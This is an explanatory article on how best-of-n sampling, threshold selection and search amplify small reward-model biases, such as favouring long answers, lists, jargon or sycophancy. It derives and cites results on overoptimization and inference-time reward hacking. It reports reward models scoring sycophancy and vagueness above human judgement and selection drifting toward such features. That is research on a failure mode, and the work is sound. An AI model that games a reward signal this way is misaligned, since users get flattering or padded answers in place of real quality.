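# How best-of-n sampling and search amplify small biases in a reward model

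## How a reward model picks among candidate answers

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model, or base model, writes n candidate answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, gives each candidate a numerical score, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Search procedures also apply this idea to unfinished answers. These methods rely on the score being a fair guide to quality, but reward models have known biases. Many of them score an answer somewhat higher for being long or formatted as a list, regardless of its content. Picking the highest-scoring answer from many candidates can therefore make long answers or lists much more common among the answers users see than among the candidates.

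*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and another gives the same three benefits as a list. Suppose the base model writes four candidates, and an unbiased reward model would score the two prose answers 1.30 and 0.60 and the two lists 1.25 and 0.20, but the actual reward model adds 0.10 to any list. The better list rises to 1.35 and overtakes the better prose answer, so the user gets the list. The weaker list rises to 0.30 and still loses. A bonus this small changes the result only when a list and a prose answer are nearly tied for first place.

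### How a reward model learns its scores

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, because people can say which of two answers is better more easily and more reliably than they can grade one answer on a scale. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked paid labellers to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a language model that could already write such summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the preferred summary of each pair tended to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

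P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 52.5 percent, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73 percent. Training is therefore logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Since the formula uses only differences, adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change these probabilities, and a score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself. This is not a problem for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats correct ordering as the property that matters in a reward model.

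The Bradley–Terry formula does not separate the reasons for a choice from features that merely correlate with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted formatting in 2,500 comparisons from a training set behind several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. Under the formula, that rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.64, and a reward model with formatting as its only input would learn exactly that bonus for lists.

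A real reward model takes the whole text as input, but it can still give credit to a feature other than content, such as list formatting. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The feature may be more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones, or it may be correlated with the qualities people judge by. If knowledgeable answers also tend to be lists, for example, then being a list predicts winning, and the fitted model gives the list format some of the weight that belongs to the knowledge. Both effects depend on the population from which the comparisons come, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove them. The paper studies direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and uses a simplified model that is linear in its features.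 The argument should carry over to a reward model of the same simple form, because the logistic loss function is the same.

A reward model can learn a stronger preference than its training data seem to contain. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, and found that reward models favoured the structured version 89.5 percent of the time. The increase from 65.5 percent in the training data is not purely amplification, because the training pairs differed in many ways besides format, and people who judged the rewritten pairs favoured structure about as often as the reward models did. Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases of a learned mistake, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), a feature's presence had an average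 correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

Length has been studied the longest, and Stiennon and colleagues treated it as a confounder in 2020. Their trained models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred these to human-written summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that reward models rely on several correlated features. Treating a bias as a bonus for a single feature is therefore a simplification, though a useful one.

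### Procedures for selecting answers

Best-of-n is the simplest procedure, and n is its only setting. A variant, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe how its one extra setting adjusts it from ignoring the scores to matching ordinary best-of-n.

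Other procedures can keep several answers, such as every candidate that scores above a threshold set by the developer. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran one such method, ReST, by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeping answers above 0.7. The threshold stays fixed, whereas the score needed to win in best-of-n tends to rise as candidates are added.

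A developer can also fine-tune the base model on the selected answers so that it writes more like them. ReST uses the answers above the threshold, and another method, RAFT, uses the best answer to each prompt. If lists were overrepresented among the selected answers, the retrained model writes more lists, and the next round of selection starts with that larger share.

Search uses a reward model while an answer is still being written. The program has the base model write several possible next steps, scores each one, keeps the most promising and continues from those. The scores often come from a process reward model, which evaluates the steps of an unfinished answer. A bias in the reward model can therefore affect the result many times before the answer is complete.

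Researchers use "rejection sampling" for several of these procedures. In statistics, the term means drawing samples from a convenient distribution and accepting each one with a probability chosen so that the accepted samples follow a target distribution. Liu and colleagues note that work on training from human feedback usually uses it to mean best-of-n, or keeping the top k of n. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses it for fine-tuning on the selected answers and reserves "best-of-N" for selection that leaves the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues show that the meanings are related, because if one trusts the reward model more and more, the statistical procedure ends up accepting only the highest-scoring candidates.

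It is hard to tell from outside how much of this reaches ordinary users. Lambert writes that chat services often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports an experiment in which a learned scoring model picked among the equivalent of 256 samples and reached 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The version of Claude that Anthropic released at the time did not use this method.

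### What the score contains

It helps to write the reward model's score for an answer, the proxy score, as a sum of three parts:

proxy score = true quality + error + δ × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, 0 if not)

True quality is what the score is supposed to measure. Experimenters approximate it with answers they can check, or with a larger "gold" reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. The last part of the score, δ, is a bonus for a favoured feature, a property that raises the score without raising true quality. The error covers every mistake unrelated to that feature, and such mistakes are common. Even carefully trained labellers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers only 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

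Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the score in much the same way in *From Lists to Emojis*. They train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, so that the sum of the two predicts which answers people chose. The division depends on what counts as quality. If a list really does serve readers better, part of the apparent bonus for lists belongs in the quality output.

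Whether a bonus is small depends on how much the candidates' scores differ otherwise. In the exercise example, the bonus of 0.10 was small compared with the gap between the best and worst answers, but large enough to reverse a gap of 0.05. δ is therefore best measured in standard deviations of the rest of the score, across candidates for the same prompt. A δ of 0.5 then means that the feature adds half a standard deviation to the score.

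The base rate, p, is the share of the base model's candidates that have the feature. Changes in this share are easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because the effects of selection add on that scale. A share of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 20 percent has −1.39. Going from 1 percent to 2 percent is about the same step in log-odds as going from 50 percent to 67 percent, because each roughly doubles the odds.

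The tail of a score distribution is its far upper end, where the winning answer comes from when n is large. A tail is light if extreme scores become rare very quickly, as extreme heights do, and heavy if they become rare slowly, as large fortunes do. In a heavy tail, the top score can be far above the second.

KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the base model would have written. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of how many times more probable selection made each chosen answer, then averaging over the chosen answers, which gives a value in nats. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable, so with 16 candidates the divergence is at most the logarithm of 16, about 2.8 nats. Researchers can use this measure to compare best-of-n with methods that retrain the model.

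### Frequency and quality

Best-of-n sampling can make a favoured feature much more common in the selected answers without making those answers worse. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a prompt that asks for five countries that start with S. The preferred answer is a numbered list, and the rejected one names five countries on a single line. Both are correct. Suppose 20 percent of the base model's answers to such a prompt are numbered lists and all the answers are equally good. A set of 16 candidates then contains at least one list 97 percent of the time. If the reward model gives lists even a tiny bonus and its scores are otherwise free of error, a list is selected whenever the set contains one. The share of lists rises from 20 percent in the base model's answers to 97 percent in the selected answers, with no change in quality.

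Candidates usually do differ in quality, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the base rate is still 20 percent, there are still 16 candidates, and quality follows the same normal distribution for lists and prose. The reward model's only error is a bonus for lists of half a standard deviation. Without the bonus, 20 percent of winners are lists, and the average winner is 1.77 standard deviations better than the average candidate. With the bonus, 37 percent of winners are lists, and the average winner is 1.72 standard deviations better. The bonus almost doubles the share of lists but reduces the benefit of selection by less than 3 percent. The loss is small because the bonus can only put a list ahead of answers that are better by less than the bonus.

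Measurements on trained models can show the same separation. Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for bold text and lists in a reward model, then trained a language model against it in several rounds. The share of answers with bold text rose from 0.37 percent to 26.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 27 percent to 55.6 percent. Meanwhile, scores moved from 30.0 to 30.7 on competition mathematics, from 63.4 to 62.8 on a programming test, and from 76.9 to 80.5 on school arithmetic. The experiment used training rather than best-of-n, and tests of mathematics and code would not detect chat answers becoming tiresome to read, but the scores do rule out a general collapse in ability alongside the jump in formatting.

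The error term can also lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues compare its effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The top-scoring candidate likewise tends to be one that the reward model overrated, and more candidates mean more chances of a large overestimate. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization occurs when true quality falls while the proxy score is still rising. It is one of four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues distinguish as selection gets stronger. Quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and recover later. Overoptimization can occur without a favoured feature, and may not occur even when the reward model strongly favours one.

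The evidence on the two questions comes from several kinds of sources. Mathematical analysis gives exact results for an assumed score distribution, but it can't establish which distributions real reward models have. Records from animal and plant breeders show the effects of selecting on measured traits over many generations, although language models do not inherit traits the way animals and plants do. When researchers plant a bias of known size in a reward model, they can attribute the change in the answers to it, but a planted bias may be cruder than one that arises by itself. Case reports from deployed chatbots cover real products and users, but they seldom separate the effects of selecting among candidates from those of training on the same scores, since companies may do both. Trials of remedies also test the explanation, because if removing a feature's bonus from the score returns the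 feature to its base rate, the bonus was the cause.

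## How often the winner carries a favoured feature

A small bonus for lists changes the winner only when the top candidates nearly tie, so its effect depends on the winner's percentile in the score distribution and on how common lists are near that percentile. The number of candidates determines the percentile, whatever the distribution. The frequency of lists there depends on the distribution, and the main calculation here assumes that scores are normal apart from the bonus. The resulting percentages are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured on a real model.

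### Where in the ranking the winner comes from

Imagine ranking a very large number of the base model's answers to one prompt by proxy score. Let u be an answer's position in this ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single candidate is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n candidates lies below u only if all n of them do, and because the base model writes them independently, the probability of that is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's position:

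density of the winner at u = n·u^(n−1)

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of selected answers in this way. The average position is n/(n+1), which is also the chance that the winner outscores one fresh answer from the base model. The density rises steeply towards u = 1 as n grows:

| Candidates | Median winner's percentile | Winners from the top 10% | Winners from the top 1% | Winners from the top 0.1% |
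|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1 | 34% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 98.9 | 99.9% | 47% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.93 | almost all | over 99.9% | 63% |

With four candidates, most winners are good but ordinary answers that the base model often writes. With 64, nearly half come from the top one percent of its answers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual tests of reward models average over the whole range of answers, most of which best-of-64 sampling never returns. A flaw confined to the top percentile would barely change a test score but could still determine about half of the outputs.

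The same density gives the share of winners that carry a feature. If f(u) is the share of answers at position u that have it, then

share of winners with the feature = ∫ f(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Gui and colleagues use this integral with true quality in place of f(u).

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, but in practice many do. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) used rewards stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps few digits, and on average only 6 to 40 percent of the rewards in a prompt's pool were distinct. Ties can only lower the winner's expected position, so the table slightly overstates how strong selection is when scores are coarse.

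### The KL divergence of best-of-n

At position u, selection multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so

KL divergence = log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000.

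Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound, and gave a simple case in which it is far above the true divergence. Suppose the base model can write only two answers, each half the time, and the reward model scores the second higher. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the second answer nearly always. This at most doubles that answer's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

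The formula is inaccurate here because the candidates repeat one another. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the base model's most likely answer. If that probability is one in a billion, the error with 1,000 candidates is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore safe for answers of a few paragraphs, but it can be badly wrong for multiple-choice letters or yes-or-no replies.

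Their proof assumes a finite set of answers, each with a different score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same bound by a different method and extended it to reward models that give several answers the same score. He also showed that equality holds when every answer has its own score, there are infinitely many possible answers, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. No real language model meets these conditions exactly, though models come close when their answers are long.

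The KL divergence is a poor guide to how much any particular feature has changed. Sorting the answers into lists and prose discards information, so the divergence between the list shares before and after selection cannot exceed the total, which is at most 1.84 nats with 16 candidates. If all the answers are equally good and lists rise from 20 to 97 percent, as in the countries example, the change in list share accounts for 1.44 nats. If quality varies and a bonus of half a standard deviation raises lists from 20 to 37 percent, the change accounts for only 0.08 nats. A developer who monitors only the KL divergence could not tell these cases apart.

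### Ceilings on a feature's frequency

However strongly the reward model favours a feature, the winner can have it only if at least one candidate does. A candidate lacks the feature with probability 1−p, and all n lack it with probability (1−p)^n, so

share of winners with the feature ≤ 1 − (1−p)^n ≤ n·p

The bound holds however the answers are scored, but selection reaches it only if every answer with the feature ranks above every answer without it. Answers with the feature then make up the top fraction p of the ranking, so the last three columns of the table above also give the maximum share of winners with the feature at base rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. A feature found in 1 percent of candidates can appear in at most 3.9 percent of winners when each winner is chosen from 4 candidates, and 47 percent when it is chosen from 64.

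The simpler bound, n·p, is useful for rare features. If one answer in 10,000 mentions a certain brand, best-of-64 sampling will pick an answer that mentions it at most 0.64 percent of the time, even if the reward model scores those answers above all others. Gui and colleagues use the same inequality to show that the top fraction q of a score distribution has almost no influence until n approaches 1/q.

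A feature that the base model never produces stays at zero for any n, because selection only picks from the answers the model generates. However, it is hard to prove that a base rate is zero. If 300 sampled answers contain no example, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which is high enough that the feature could appear in a large share of winners chosen from 64 candidates. Base rates also differ between prompts, but the ceiling of 1 − (1−p)^n still holds when p is the average rate, because the curve flattens as p rises.

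Common features have less room to grow. With four candidates, selection can raise a feature's frequency by at most 47 percentage points, from a base rate of 37 percent to 84 percent. This agrees with a bound that Mroueh lists for total variation distance, the largest change in probability that selection can cause for any set of answers. With 16 candidates, the limit is 78 points.

### The effect of a bonus when scores are normal

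The ceilings apply to a reward model that ranks every candidate with the feature above every candidate without it. When the bias is slight, how often the winner carries the feature also depends on the distribution of the rest of the score. Suppose that, across the candidates for one prompt, the rest of the score is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whether or not a candidate has the feature. The feature then adds δ to the score.

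Suppose the winning score is s. The other candidates only had to score less than s, which reveals nothing further about whether the winner has the feature. The winner is therefore like any candidate that happened to score s. If it lacks the feature, the rest of its score is s. If it has the feature, the rest is only s − δ, which is easier to reach. The normal density is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the ratio of the two likelihoods is

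e^(−(s−δ)²/2) / e^(−s²/2) = e^(δs − δ²/2)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio multiplies the odds that a candidate has the feature. Taking logarithms, and writing logit(p) for the log-odds of the base rate, gives

log-odds of the feature at winning score s = logit(p) + δs − δ²/2

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a candidate whose true reward takes one of two values. The same algebra applies to a feature that is present or absent. The log-odds rise by the area under a curve between s − δ and s, where the curve's height is the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls. For normal errors the curve is a straight line, and the area is δs − δ²/2.

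If the base rate is 10 percent, the log-odds start at −2.20. With a winning score of 3, a bonus of 0.1 standard deviations adds 0.30 to the log-odds and subtracts 0.005, which raises the feature's share of winners to about 13 percent. A bonus of 0.5 raises it to 31 percent, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 58 percent, almost six times the base rate.

The rule gives the share at one winning score, but winning scores vary. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, a 20 percent base rate and a bonus of 0.5, the average winner scored about 1.9 including the bonus. Putting that average into the rule gives 36 percent, close to the 37 percent from averaging over all winning scores.

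### How slowly the winning score rises

The number of candidates affects the rule only through s. The average maximum of n standard normal draws has no simple formula, but *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an integral that a computer can evaluate. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) tabulates values up to n = 200: 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.34 for 64 and 2.75 for 200. For 1,000 draws the average is 3.24.

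For large n, the average top score grows like √(2 ln n). At practical sizes this is only a loose upper bound, giving 3.72 for 1,000 draws. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives a correction term that lowers the estimate to 3.27. With or without the correction, each doubling of n adds less than the one before. Going from 100 to 200 candidates raises the average top score by 0.24, which multiplies the feature's odds by only 1.024 when the bonus is 0.1.

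The table below applies the log-odds rule to a base rate of 10 percent. The second column, based on Gwern's table and approximations, gives the number of candidates at which the top score would average s without any bonus.

| Winning score s | Candidates | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 27 | 12% | 21% | 33% |
| 3 | about 450 | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| 4 | about 20,000 | 14% | 42% | 79% |
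| 5 | about 2 million | 15% | 54% | 91% |

A large bonus also raises the winning score, so the table understates its effect for a given number of candidates. With 450 candidates and δ = 1, the average winning score is about 3.3, and the winner carries the feature 65 percent of the time, averaged over all winning scores. For δ = 0.5 the average is 32 percent, close to the table's value.

One pass of best-of-n therefore does not make a slight bias dominant when scores are normally distributed. Raising a feature's share of winners from 10 to 50 percent takes about 80 candidates if the bonus is 1, roughly 200,000 if it is 0.5, and more than 10^100 if it is 0.1. The share approaches 100 percent as n grows for any positive bonus, but a result by Gui and colleagues for normal errors implies that the share of winners without the feature shrinks more slowly than any power of n. The limit therefore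 has no practical importance for small bonuses. These results do not apply to repeated rounds of selection and retraining.

The winning score can rise slowly even if scores are not exactly normal. Mroueh proves that if the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, in a sense he defines, the average gain in score is at most the standard deviation times the square root of twice the KL divergence. For 1,000 candidates, this bound is 3.44 standard deviations, not far above the 3.24 for normal scores. The bound applies only to the winning score, and the effect of a bonus at that score still depends on the shape of the distribution.

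### Converting a learned bias into δ

δ is the learned bonus divided by the standard deviation of the rest of the score. The formatting counts by Bharadwaj and colleagues correspond to a bonus of 0.64 for lists. If the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 1 for a given prompt, δ is 0.64, and a feature with a base rate of 10 percent appears in 38 percent of winners with a score of 3. If the standard deviation is 4, δ is 0.16 and the feature appears in 15 percent of those winners.

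The same reward model can therefore be nearly neutral on one prompt and strongly biased on another. If the base model answers a prompt in much the same way each time, the bonus has only small differences in score to overcome. The spread of scores across a whole test set can't stand in for the spread within each prompt, because it also includes differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't affect the choice among answers to the same prompt.

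### How well the assumptions fit

Measured scores are only roughly normal. *BEACON* (2025) found bell-shaped distributions for both correct and incorrect answers with one of Nvidia's Nemotron reward models, though some prompts departed from this pattern. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) scored answers to individual prompts with three reward models and consistently found two peaks in the scores, which fit a mixture of two normal distributions. The paper suggests that training on comparisons pushes preferred and rejected answers into separate clusters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 answers per prompt with a gold reward model, and the scores for its four example prompts also deviated from a normal distribution.

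The log-odds rule requires only the upper tail of the scores to be normal, because at a winning score of s it uses only the densities at s and s − δ. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The main body of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. The rule still works for such scores, provided that s and δ are in units of the normal curve that fits the tail and p is the share of the feature in that part of the distribution. If lists are more common in the upper of two clusters, for example, the base rate over all candidates is too low to use as p. Two examples are too few to show that normal tails are typical, and a heavier tail would weaken the effect of the bonus at very high scores.

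The assumption of equal spread is more fragile. Suppose lists get no bonus, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, compared with 1 for prose. List scores are then more often very high or very low, and best-of-n returns only the high ones. If lists make up 10 percent of samples, they make up 18 percent of winners with a score of 3, which is a larger rise than a bonus of 0.1 produces. Among winners with a score of 5, their share is 47 percent. If the standard deviation of list scores is 0.9, their share at a winning score of 3 falls to 4 percent.

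Gui and colleagues prove a related result for true quality, which they call "scale beats shift". A difference in spread affects the log-odds in proportion to s², whereas a bonus affects them in proportion to s. The spreads could differ if the reward model makes larger errors on a format that was rare in its training data. An audit that compares only the average scores of lists and prose would miss the difference.

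### Features that vary by degree, such as length

Length has no base rate, because every answer has some length. The useful quantity is the correlation between length and proxy score among candidates for the same prompt. Assume that length and score are jointly normal. An answer's length is then its expected length given its score, plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Choosing the top score changes the first part and leaves the remainder alone, so

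expected extra length of the winner = correlation × standard deviation of length × expected maximum

Statisticians call the length of the top-scoring answer a concomitant of the maximum, meaning a second quantity measured on an item that was selected for the first. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits the result to David and Galambos and uses it to speed up database searches.

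If reward and answer length have a correlation of 0.3, and length has a standard deviation of 100 words, best-of-16 adds 0.3 × 100 × 1.77, or about 53 words, to the average answer. Best-of-64 adds 70 words and best-of-1,000 adds 97. Going from 16 to 1,000 candidates requires generating more than 60 times as many answers but less than doubles the extra length.

For the same correlation, Pham's formula for the variance of a concomitant implies that winners' lengths still vary almost as much as the candidates', with a standard deviation of about 95 to 97 words for any n from 16 upwards. About 71 percent of winners are longer than the average candidate with n = 16, and about 84 percent with n = 1,000. Many selected answers are still short, so someone who reads only a few could easily miss a bias that is obvious in the average.

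A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some reward models. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and score for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model chose the longest answer for 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent by chance. Under the jointly normal assumption, a correlation of 0.31 predicts about 32 percent, close to the observed rate. This is only a rough check, because the reported correlation pools answers to different prompts, and some questions may call for answers that are both longer and higher-scoring.

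*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty about corrections for length. Earlier corrections often target the correlation between length and reward pooled over all prompts, and removing it may not remove the correlation within each prompt. The sign of the correlation also varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues asked a language model to expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, and compared how often each reward model preferred the short and long versions to an incorrect solution. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the long versions, but several newer ones penalized them, probably because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity. The formula still applies when the correlation is negative, and best-of-n then makes answers shorter.

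When the bonus is small, the length formula and the log-odds rule nearly agree. If a feature is scored as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the length formula gives an expected rise in its share of about p(1−p) × δ × expected maximum. With a base rate p of 10 percent, a bonus δ of 0.1 and an expected maximum of 3, the share rises by 2.7 percentage points to 12.7 percent, compared with 13.0 percent from the log-odds rule.

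### Selection by threshold

Keeping every answer that scores above a fixed threshold gives similar results under the same assumptions. The odds that an accepted answer has the feature are the original odds times the probability of accepting an answer with the feature, divided by the probability of accepting one without it. With a base rate of 10 percent and a threshold of 3, bonuses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 raise the feature's share of accepted answers to 13, 34 and 65 percent. These figures are equal to or above those for a winning score of exactly 3 because accepted answers score above the threshold. Their average score without a bonus would be 3.28, by a standard formula that Li and colleagues use to estimate tails.

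For continuous features, the average score of the accepted answers replaces the expected maximum. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. This is almost the same as best-of-16, so keeping the top tenth also adds about 53 words in the length example. If the developer accepts a fraction a of all answers, the ceiling on the feature's share among them becomes p/a, which is ten times the base rate p when a is one tenth.

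With a fixed threshold, doubling the number of candidates doubles the expected number of accepted answers but leaves the expected mix of lists and prose unchanged. The developer has to raise the threshold to make selection stricter.

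## Why the top of the score distribution decides the outcome

If a reward model adds a bonus of half a standard deviation for a feature that 10 percent of candidates have, and the rest of the score is normally distributed, then 31 percent of winners with a score of 3 will have that feature. Under other distributions, the same bonus may barely matter or may decide almost every winner. The size of the effect depends on how quickly scores thin out near the top, which also determines whether selection finds good answers.

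### The log-odds rule for any distribution

Let f be the density of the rest of the score, and assume that it is the same for answers with and without the feature. The earlier derivation for normal scores then generalizes to

log-odds of the feature at winning score s = logit(p) + ln[f(s − δ)/f(s)]

The last term compares how common the values s − δ and s are for the rest of the score. If s − δ is three times as common as s, the feature's odds triple. For a normal distribution the term equals δs − δ²/2, as before. It grows with s because the normal density falls by a larger factor over the same distance farther above the mean. Between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations the density falls by a factor of 1.9, and between 4 and 4.5 it falls by a factor of 8.4.

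### Ties and upper limits

Suppose the score is a pass/fail check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Half of the candidates pass, whether or not they have the feature, and 10 percent have it. If the developer breaks ties at random, 10 percent of winners have the feature. Now add a tiny bonus. Any passing answer with the feature beats every passing answer without it. Each candidate has a 5 percent chance of both passing and having the feature, so with 32 candidates

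share of winners with the feature = 1 − 0.95^32 = 81 percent

This leaves out the chance that no candidate passes, about one in four billion. No scoring method can exceed 97 percent at this base rate. The share is 21 percent with 4 candidates and 96 percent with 64.

A bonus of a thousandth of a point has the same effect here as a bonus of half a point, so an audit would be wrong to dismiss a bias because it is small. The winners still pass the check whenever any candidate does, so the feature spreads without lowering measured quality. Harder problems produce fewer ties among passing answers. If only 5 percent of candidates pass, the share of winners with the feature is 34 percent with 32 candidates.

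Gui and colleagues found tied scores in 73 percent of prompts for the median pairing of task and reward model. Ties that come from rounding do not, on average, strengthen the reward model's own bias. That bias enters the score before rounding, so the small bonus it gives an answer may lift the score to the next step or disappear. The danger comes from using a second scorer or a fixed rule to break the ties.

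An upper limit on the score can have a similar effect. Suppose a grader's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the feature adds 0.05. The density is flat between 0.05 and 1, so the bonus doesn't change the feature's odds there. But only answers with the feature can score above 1, and each candidate has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. The feature appears in 17 percent of winners with 16 candidates, 45 percent with 100 and over 99 percent with 1,000. The bonus is only 0.17 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, a bonus of that size would put the feature in about 16 percent of winners with 1,000 candidates.

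The bonus becomes decisive when many answers score just below the limit on the scale where the bonus is added. A limit alone does not have this effect. For example, a logistic function squeezes normally distributed scores between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Best-of-n uses only the order, so the winners stay the same.

### Exponential and heavy tails

The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back, so its log density falls at a constant rate of √2 per standard deviation away from the peak. A bonus of 0.5 therefore adds 0.71 to the log-odds at every winning score above 0.5, and the feature's share levels off at 18 percent. With 16 candidates, more than 99 percent of winners score above 0.5, so generating more candidates has almost no effect on the feature's share.

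In a heavy tail, the log density falls more and more slowly as the score s rises. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it falls at a rate of about 4/s at high scores. A bonus of 0.5 therefore adds about 2/s to the log-odds that a candidate with score s has the favored feature. As s grows, this increase shrinks towards zero and the feature's frequency returns to its base rate of 10 percent. The top candidate is often so far ahead of the second that a bonus of 0.5 can't change their order.

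The table compares the three distributions for a base rate of 10 percent and a bonus of 0.5. Each row uses the score that one in N answers without the feature would exceed, which is roughly the score of the best of N candidates.

| N | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 18% | 22% |
| 100 | 24% | 18% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 18% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 51% | 18% | 10% |

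With few candidates, a bias affects the outcome more when scores are heavy-tailed than when they are normal, the reverse of what happens in the limit of large n. Much of the heavy-tailed distribution's variance comes from rare extremes, and most of its scores are closer together than normal scores are. A bonus of half a standard deviation therefore moves a candidate past more of the others. At the values of n that developers commonly use, a heavy tail does little to reduce the effect of a bias.

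### The same rule applied to quality

The calculation also works with true quality as the signal and the reward model's error as the noise. If a good answer's quality adds one point to its score, that point replaces the bonus, and the result depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1.

*Sample, Don't Search* shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n with normally distributed scores approximately multiplies each answer's probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is about √(2 ln n)/σ and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This is called an exponential tilt. With σ = 1 and 1,000 candidates, λ is about 3.1 after the paper's correction for finite n. A bonus of δ multiplies the feature's odds by e^(λδ), which is the log-odds rule without its small term δ²/2.

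Gui and colleagues work out the tilt for other error distributions. They assume that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of quality. The outcome for large n then depends on the rate at which the log density of the error falls at very high scores:

- If the rate grows without limit, as with normal errors, the winners approach the best quality that the base model can produce.
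- If it settles at a positive constant, as with Laplace errors, the winners' quality levels off somewhere between the average and the best.
- If it falls to zero, as with Student's t or log-normal errors, the winners return to the base model's average quality.

Suppose half of the candidates are correct, correct answers score one point higher, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, a winner with a score of 4 is correct 97 percent of the time, and this percentage rises with the score. With Laplace errors, accuracy never exceeds 80 percent. With Student's t errors, accuracy rises and then declines towards 50 percent as the number of candidates grows. Gui and colleagues calculated that it peaks at 5 candidates for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors barely moved these peaks.

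Increasing n never lowers expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality, if the logarithm of the error density is concave, meaning that it falls at a constant or increasing rate. Normal, Laplace and logistic errors all meet this condition. For any error distribution that doesn't, there is a case with two levels of quality in which a higher score sometimes indicates a worse answer.

The decline in quality can come too late to be noticed. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality clearly declined at every level of correlation between score and quality that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

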